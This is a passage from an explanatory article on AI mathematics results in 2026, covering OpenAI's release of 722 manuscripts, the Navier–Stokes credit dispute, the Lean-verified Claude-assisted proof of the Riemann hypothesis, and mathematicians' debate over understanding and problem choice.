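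Writing a proof in Lean also adds a lot of work. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of prose, but a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that the standard library did not contain. A model could have found a correct argument for one of the 68 and used up its budget before finishing the translation into Lean.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

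On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that it said had solved the Navier–Stokes problem a month before. This time it also published the number of problems it had tried, which was roughly 4,000 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, citing OpenAI's public repository.

OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Hindustan Times (2026) counts at least 372 solved problems, 127 of them with formal proofs. On that count, the model solved 9.3% of the 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, or 3.2% if only those with formal proofs are included.

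The true share could be higher than 9.3%, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It could also be lower if some of the proofs without a Lean version are wrong.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, puts the number of results at 377. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives neither figure. Both could be right, since a family may contain more than one result worth counting. Using 377 would raise the solved share only slightly, to 9.4%.

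OpenAI says the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service. That average covers only the successes. If all 4,000 attempts had taken three hours each, the total would be about 32 hours for each family of results. The real figure is probably higher, because failed attempts tend to run longer. In Epoch AI's trial, Astra's failures used up the whole budget.

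Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI names two exceptions to its usual procedure. One is a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a person also edited for readability. The other is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

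An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used for such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing but did not name the model or publish the prompts. A single prompt can contain a lot of mathematical advice or none, so outsiders can't judge how independently the model worked without seeing the prompts.

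OpenAI also hasn't released data on which problems the model failed. This is a serious omission, because the 9.3% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the other 3,628 problems were mostly famous conjectures or minor questions that a specialist could answer in a week.

### Corrections and checks since October

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the main argument of one and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that OpenAI revised another fourteen. Some of the revisions repaired proofs or corrected claims, and one updated a citation.

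Those seventeen manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is not an error rate, because it covers only the faults found in the first few days. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, so nobody could have read them all carefully in that time. The 127 Lean proofs are much more reliable, provided that their formal statements match the original problems.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field. Only seven seemed significant to him, and only one had a formal proof. This is one mathematician's opinion about one subject, and OpenAI would presumably dispute it, but it suggests that the problems counted as "solved" vary widely in importance, as with the Erdős problems.

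Bloom's list is a better check because he picked the problems before the release. Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. OpenAI's release contained solutions to many of the 17. By early October, another OpenAI model had therefore solved several problems that Astra had failed to solve in August.

### Why 9% and 3% are not comparable

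The share of problems that OpenAI's unreleased model solved is about three times the share of the Erdős set that Astra solved, but that does not make OpenAI's model three times as good at research.

| | First Proof, second batch | FrontierMath Erdős | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 10 with unpublished proofs | 68 open conjectures | About 4,000, with no list of failures |
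| Who chose them | The organisers, from mathematicians' own research | Bloom | OpenAI |
| Model | Four public systems | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra | Unreleased internal model |
| Budget | 24 hours for all ten, no spending limit | $300 and 72 hours per problem | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per published result |
| Human help | None | None | None beyond the prompt for most results, according to OpenAI |
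| Checking | Two or three expert referees per proof | Lean | Lean for 127 results |
| Solved | 6 or 7 of 10 by the best system | 2 of 68 (3%) | At least 372 claimed (9.3%) |

Every row differs, and the choice of problems probably matters most. Bloom picked his 68 problems for difficulty, but that is weaker evidence than it seems that OpenAI's 4,000 were easier on average. If OpenAI's release included solutions to just seven of Bloom's problems, the model solved over 10% of his list, slightly more than its share of the 4,000. Epoch AI's tally implies that the release included solutions to at most 17 of them, or 25%.

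The standard of proof also differs. Astra got no credit for an argument it could not write in Lean, while most of the 372 families count as solved without a formal proof. Counting only the 127 formally proved results lowers OpenAI's share to about Astra's, but the match is a coincidence. OpenAI is still adding Lean proofs, so its share partly depends on how many proofs it has translated so far.

Epoch AI could still make a fair comparison by running the unreleased model on Bloom's list under its own rules, but it would have to leave out the problems whose solutions the model might have seen in training.

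### The closest substitute for Steinhardt's test

In footnote 6, Steinhardt proposed giving a model and a mathematics faculty five random theorems from a combinatorics journal. Of these trials, First Proof's second batch is the closest to that test, because its problems are statements from current research, their proofs were unpublished, and experts judged the answers.

The largest difference is that no mathematicians competed with the models. Each contributor had already solved their own problem, taking as much time as they needed, so the human score is ten out of ten by design. Steinhardt's median professor would be seeing the problems for the first time.

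The trial only loosely met his other conditions. The organisers balanced the set across fields rather than choosing problems at random, and only one of the ten was in algebraic combinatorics, so the results are weak evidence about the journal he named. The journal's theorems might be easier on average, since nobody has removed the ones that weaker models can prove, but some have proofs much longer than eight pages.

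Even so, the median member of a good department would very likely lose. Few professors could prove even two of ten statements from ten specialities in a day, while the best system proved six or seven. Given several months, a professor might learn enough about one or two of the subjects to match the system on those, but Steinhardt's rule also compares the time taken. A publicly available system would probably have passed a test much like his by June 2026, four years before the date by which he gave a pass an even chance. First Proof did not measure how specialists would do on new problems in their own field.

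FrontierMath Erdős is a poor substitute, although Astra might technically win on it. Almost every professor would solve none of its 68 problems in three days, so solving two would be enough to beat them. But the problems are so hard that the result would be very weak evidence of how Astra compares with professors on the ordinary theorems that fill most journals.

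## Single theorems, from a retracted claim in 2025 to the Riemann hypothesis in 2026

Trials with a fixed list of problems measure how often a model succeeds. They are a poor measure of the hardest problem it can solve, since a model that solves one great problem in a thousand would score almost zero. Individual theorems are better evidence of that limit, but they don't show how a model typically performs. In just over a year, the best-known AI results went from a claim that OpenAI had to withdraw to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

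### Erdős problems that people had already solved

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. He marks a problem as open when he doesn't personally know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post.

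The search was still useful, because an ordinary keyword search will miss a result that an old paper states in unfamiliar terms or proves in passing. But finding an existing proof is very different from inventing one, and asking Bloom beforehand would have prevented the mistake.

### Two counterexamples

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs. A carefully scaled square grid gives more, though the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough.

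OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that a model had disproved this, which means there are arbitrarily large sets of points that beat the limit for some fixed δ. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as the first time a large language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, then guided ChatGPT to write a complete Lean version by 26 June, which assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. In an account reposted by skybrian-links, a mathematician who works on formal proofs called the code sometimes horrible and sometimes decent, but said it had changed his view of what was possible.

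The July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was much easier to check. The conjecture is about maps that send each point to another point by polynomial formulas. For example, one map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) reverses it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map must reverse the first.

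A counterexample is a set of formulas with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. Anyone with algebra software can check it by calculating the determinant and substituting the two points, without trusting the model or following its reasoning. The conjecture had a long history of faulty proofs, but a counterexample of this kind leaves very little room for a hidden mistake.

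### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The main one is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = νΔ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (how much it resists flowing) and *f* any force from outside. The Millennium Prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always continues to do so, or whether the equations can break down, for instance by giving an infinite speed after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem accepts an example of breakdown even if a smooth outside force helps to cause it.

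On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved this forced version. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* describes an 88-hour effort by thousands of AI agents working in parallel. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026), an opinion piece, says the computing cost $15 million to $20 million, many times the value of the prize. It also says OpenAI started after rumours on social media that its rival Anthropic had already solved the problem.

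Anthropic had not, but one of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, had been working on related equations in a personal capacity with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, using several AI tools, including OpenAI's. They released their results a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of seizing on the problem after word of their research spread, and of copying an unusual approach that had taken them months to develop. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

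The dispute matters for judging the model as well as the people. If OpenAI's agents found the approach themselves, they did in 88 hours something that two good mathematicians had spent months on. If someone gave the agents the main idea, their speed on the remaining work is still impressive, but less so. Nobody outside the two groups can settle this from the public evidence.

The result is probably right. OpenAI had the proof translated automatically into a form a computer can check, but in late November Gulf News reported that mathematicians thought it looked correct and still had not fully vetted it. Experts also have to confirm that the formal statement describes the real problem, and a statement about fluids needs many more definitions than one about whole numbers.

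Buckmaster and Alpöge went further on 20 November with a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. This is harder to prove because no one can design a force to cause the breakdown. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released at the time, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, so the result remains a claim.

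### What the Riemann hypothesis says

On the same day, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website about an even more famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. A smooth formula estimates the number of primes very well. Up to a million, it gives about 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error always stays small, at most a constant times √*x* · log *x* for the primes up to *x*.

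Riemann's own statement was about the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, it is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the other points have a real part of exactly 1/2.

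The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker statement that the real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI's October release included two proofs of it. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. He calls the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

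Forecasters had not expected it either. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The wider public had a little warning in August, when Anthropic announced that a Claude model it had not yet released had strengthened an old theorem connected with the hypothesis.

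### Alpöge's account of who did what

Alpöge says he started serious work on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises his timeline, in which he tried several approaches in October, found the decisive combination of methods on 15 November, and had a proof of a more general statement the next day.

His starting point was a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved a similar statement about equations in finite number systems, where the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis limits how many solutions an equation can have. His argument goes roughly like this:

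- Build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and make it vanish there *m* times over, as (*x* − 3)² vanishes twice at 3.
- A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats.
- Each solution uses up *m* of them, so there are at most *d*/*m* solutions.

Stepanov took derivatives, as in calculus, to show that the polynomial vanishes *m* times at each solution. Ordinary whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't carry over directly. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a long chain of theta lifts. These operations turn one highly symmetrical function into another of a different type. He had to choose the chain's length, and International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with suggesting the square root of *X*, a quantity in the argument.

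According to this account, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied several of the crucial steps. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

He is the only source for this division of work, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The announcement came the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. He called the timing "horrible" and said he had delayed the announcement by several days. He admits that he doesn't understand the whole argument, which makes his account more credible, because a mathematician trying to claim the credit would be unlikely to admit that. Someone trying to promote Claude might, though, so a record of his exchanges with Claude would be better evidence.

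### The four checks

Alpöge released the Lean code, which has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. Understanding AI guesses that this is more Lean than people had ever written. Many news reports said that Claude's written version ran to 250,000 pages, a figure that Alpöge later apologised for and called a joke, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

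The next day, the communities around Lean and its library, Mathlib, declared the statement and the proof correct, and the non-profit that develops Lean endorsed the declaration. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they applied four criteria. The criteria came from a blog post of 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release, so nobody had adjusted them to suit this proof.

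**The statement is the right one.** Someone could prove an easier theorem and call it the Riemann hypothesis, but Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the infinite sum has no finite value there. A number theorist can read the definition in a minute and judge it without reading the other 17 million lines.

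**The code compiles.** Compiling turns the source code into the detailed proof that a checker reads. A missing file or unfinished step would normally cause an error or a warning. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and produced the same exported proof.

**The code proves that statement.** Even with a good definition in Mathlib, a line in a huge program could change what a name or symbol means. The communities therefore wrote a separate file containing only the statement and using only Mathlib. Two independent tools showed that this statement was identical to the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code.

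**The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel is software and could have a bug, so the communities ran the exported proof through the kernel and several other checkers, some written by outsiders in different programming languages. A bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, according to Hindustan Times. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. The exported file contains only data, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with these checks.

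Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed log of his tests in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reports that the main theorems depend on only three axioms, all standard in Lean. This rules out a proof that assumes the Riemann hypothesis somewhere in the middle. A checker called nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, while con-leche took just over three.

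The log also records some checks that did not finish. Five files exceeded a step limit in one checker and passed after Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not check the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it. These checks stopped because of limits in the tools, and none of them found a fault in the argument. The checkers' results do not depend on who starts them, so Sutherland's use of Claude Code to run the tests does not make them circular. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the proof and repeat the tests.

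After this, the proof is extremely unlikely to be wrong. An error would have to escape several separately written checkers, or be in a short definition that specialists have examined for years. Journal referees have never checked a long proof this thoroughly.

### The generalised hypothesis

Alpöge also claimed the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Keating calls "vastly more important". Mathematicians use the name for several statements of different strength. Alpöge's version covers Dirichlet L-functions, but not the much wider family of L-functions that come from elliptic curves and other objects. Dirichlet L-functions are similar to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

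The communities' certificate mentions only the classical hypothesis. Sutherland's tests cover five theorems, including the one about Dirichlet L-functions. By the evening of 20 November, two independent checkers had accepted the full proof of all five, and con-leche had matched the theorems with separately written statements. The day after the certificate, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) described the generalised hypothesis as verified too.

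The generalised proof has passed the same kind of computer tests, but the communities have not publicly vouched for its statement as they did for the classical one. This gap is small, because the statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and an expert could examine it quickly. International Business Times' more recent report, from December, still limits the certificate to the classical hypothesis.

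### The prize and a proof without AI

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Nobody had published a full readable version by December, so no award is possible before the end of 2028. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic and told the BBC that discussions were under way and that the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

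The two-year wait gives people time to find mistakes, so it is not evidence against the proof. Most of that checking has already been done in Lean. The committee may have more trouble deciding who should receive the money than whether the proof is correct.

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced another proof, by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. He didn't fully trust AI systems with his ideas, because a model might later produce a proof without crediting him. His draft is about 900 pages long, uses a completely different approach, and is incomplete. He said it was in no state for submission.

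Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the draft credible and said it had no major gaps, according to a news report excerpted by Off the Kuff. A former supervisor may be generous, and checking 900 pages by hand will take a long time. If the draft is correct, one person working alone was close to a proof at the same time as Claude and Alpöge. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, had told AFP, "I don't think any human was about to find this". He was talking about Alpöge's argument, and he may still be right about that route.

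### High-rank elliptic curves

On 19 November, the day before the announcement, Quanta Magazine reported on a problem that showed AI's current limits. An elliptic curve is the set of points satisfying an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. If two points on the curve have coordinates that are fractions, the line through them usually meets the curve at a third such point, so a few starting points can generate infinitely many others. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed. Most elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians have long competed to find curves with high rank. In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one with a rank of at least 29, beating Elkies's 2006 record.

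A solution to this problem is an equation and a list of points, and a computer can check that the points lie on the curve and are independent. Steinhardt thought this kind of clear, automatic feedback would make mathematics easy to automate. But the check may not show whether a system is getting closer to a solution, and a blind search is almost hopeless because nearly all curves have low rank. Elkies and Klagsbrun used theory to find a special family of curves, then searched within it.

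The case also shows how uneven progress is. A model may help prove a statement that no one had been able to prove for 167 years, yet struggle to improve a record that people can beat with well-chosen computer searches.

### Counterexamples and universal statements

A sceptic could say that AI's famous results are mostly counterexamples, which suit a machine that can try very many possibilities. This description fits several of the cases well.

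| Problem | Outcome | What the solver had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | Disproved | One map that breaks the rule |
| Unit distance conjecture | Disproved | Arbitrarily large sets of points, with a proof that they work |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Breakdown claimed | One flow and force, with a proof that the flow breaks down |
| Riemann hypothesis | Proved | An argument that covers every zero |

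Search helps most in the first row. In the next two, someone also has to prove that the example behaves as claimed, because nobody can test infinitely many points or simulate a fluid with perfect accuracy. The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case against the objection, because computers had already checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, and checking more would never have proved it.

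Claude may still have searched through a huge number of possible arguments. Mathematicians do that too, though far more slowly, and choosing which arguments to try is a large part of their skill. It would be more worrying if Claude's proof consisted of endless casework, like AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 of the 2024 olympiad. That is a reasonable suspicion because the proof is 17 million lines long, but the early descriptions don't support it. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist at Jean Monnet University, wrote that the proof basically contains the last 50 years of number theory "in all branches of the discipline".

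### The jockey and the horse

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge picked Stepanov's method as the model for the proof and steered Claude towards it for weeks. Most people could not have done that, so the proof doesn't show that Claude can solve such problems when a non-expert asks it to.

The October release is better evidence of what a model can do alone. But its result on the zeta function did not follow OpenAI's usual single-prompt procedure, so it isn't clear that a model has made progress on the Riemann hypothesis without guidance. Anthropic could test this by giving Claude only the statement, without access to Alpöge's proof, and counting how many attempts succeed.

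The objection loses some of its force because Alpöge's plan left much of the difficulty unresolved. Number theorists had known Stepanov's method for more than fifty years and had long hoped to carry ideas of that kind over to whole numbers, but none had managed it. His plan was valuable, but it would have remained a plan without mathematics that he says he has not yet mastered. Nestor Guillen, a visiting professor at New York University, thought the exchange showed AI working "more like a tool". That is fair in that Alpöge was in charge, but less apt given that the AI's mathematics had gone beyond his own by the end.

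This help has limited bearing on Steinhardt's forecast about well-posed theorems, because a professional mathematician with the same plan but no AI would almost certainly not have finished the proof in six weeks.

### A correct proof that nobody can explain

Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the code, called the situation "ridiculous", because mathematicians know the proof is correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". Few people had doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers already assumed it, so knowing that it is true changes less than an outsider might expect. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why it was true.

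Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. By the usual professional standards he has a point, because an author normally has to answer questions about an argument, and Alpöge has left much of that work to others. Alpöge later wrote on X that the code was "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first.

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended him. Borrowing an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, he compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right book in a library of all possible books. Alpöge did not claim to have written it in the traditional sense. "Now the work on RH can begin", Calegari wrote. His view seems the more sensible one in this case, because keeping a correct proof secret until one person had understood it would have delayed everyone else, and Alpöge was open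 about what he didn't know.

With the Riemann hypothesis, the computer has checked the details, but people are still looking for the idea. Mathematicians faced a similar problem with Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, except that they understood the idea and could not check the details. The proof consisted of hundreds of pages of argument and a great deal of computer calculation. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the referees gave up after years without being able to certify the whole proof, and Hales turned to a formal computer check.

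Mathematicians may find an accessible explanation fairly soon. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a draft explanation within two days, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, is confident that mathematicians will succeed, according to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*. The complaint would then apply only to the first few months. Without such an explanation, the machine's proof will have taught people surprisingly little.

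### The medallists' letter

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal had raised this problem before the Riemann proof. Their joint letter of 11 September came three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement and had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Tao (2026) writes in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the letter grew out of about a week of discussions. The signatories accept that models can solve major problems in many fields, but object to what companies are doing with that ability.

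They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians set hard problems partly because people learn so much while working on them. If companies treat the problems as trophies and produce answers quickly, they may use up the questions that would have trained students and led to new ideas. Tao went further in an October lecture at Caltech, saying that more "blind optimization" of problem-solving was now harming mathematics.

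Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who refused to sign, gives a good example of what the signatories want to protect. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the cubes and looked at the gaps between them, then at the gaps between the gaps:

- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Gaps: 7, 19, 37, 61
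- Gaps between those: 12, 18, 24
- Gaps between those: 6, 6

He discovered that *n*th powers always end in a constant row of *n*!, which is 6 for cubes. This didn't help with Fermat's Last Theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he met it later at school.

Gowers agrees that mathematics is in crisis. He didn't sign the letter, because he thinks it treats one kind of mathematician as the right kind. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, and others want to understand in order to solve problems. He is closer to the second group. His research group in Cambridge had hoped to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, and he concedes that language models can now do so without any of the group's insights.

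Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is more dismissive. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well", since ideas of what counts as understanding have changed many times. Mathematicians already use the classification of finite simple groups, although no single person has fully absorbed its human proof, which runs to thousands of pages. This is a good argument against rejecting AI proofs, but it doesn't address the worry about students, who need hard, solvable problems and a reason to spend years on them.

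Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that understanding matters for practical reasons, because people who lack it can't work out what they need to know. An engineer with a machine that answers any mathematical question may still ask the wrong one. András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, agrees that human understanding must be preserved but opposes keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he admits that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs, and complains that many recent statements confuse this fear with the aims of research.

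### Choosing problems and building theories

In each of these cases, a person had chosen the problem, often long ago. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and Erdős asked about unit distances in 1946. OpenAI's staff decided to attack Navier–Stokes because they thought a competitor was ahead. No model noticed an interesting question that people had overlooked and persuaded them it was worth asking. The results so far provide no good evidence against this part of the sceptics' case, although a fair test would have to let models choose their own problems, and none of these projects did.

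Theory-building is harder to judge. Mathematicians could not subtract three from two until someone had invented negative numbers, and many expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to require a similar invention. In March 2026, Tao said people prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If they were right, Claude and Alpöge must have found one or the other.

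But the expectation may have been wrong. Researchers who studied OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis found many familiar ideas that, according to Keating, nobody had had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. He thinks the new proof uses "completely different ingredients". Maynard says it is too early to tell how much is a deep conceptual advance and how much is a very large combination of existing techniques.

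A combination of known ideas would still be a great achievement. It would mean that known mathematics reached much further than mathematicians had realised, and that a model could prove many other statements in the same way by drawing on more of it than any person can. It would not settle whether a model can invent a concept as useful as negative numbers. To find out, mathematicians will have to read the proof and see whether they can use any of its ideas elsewhere.
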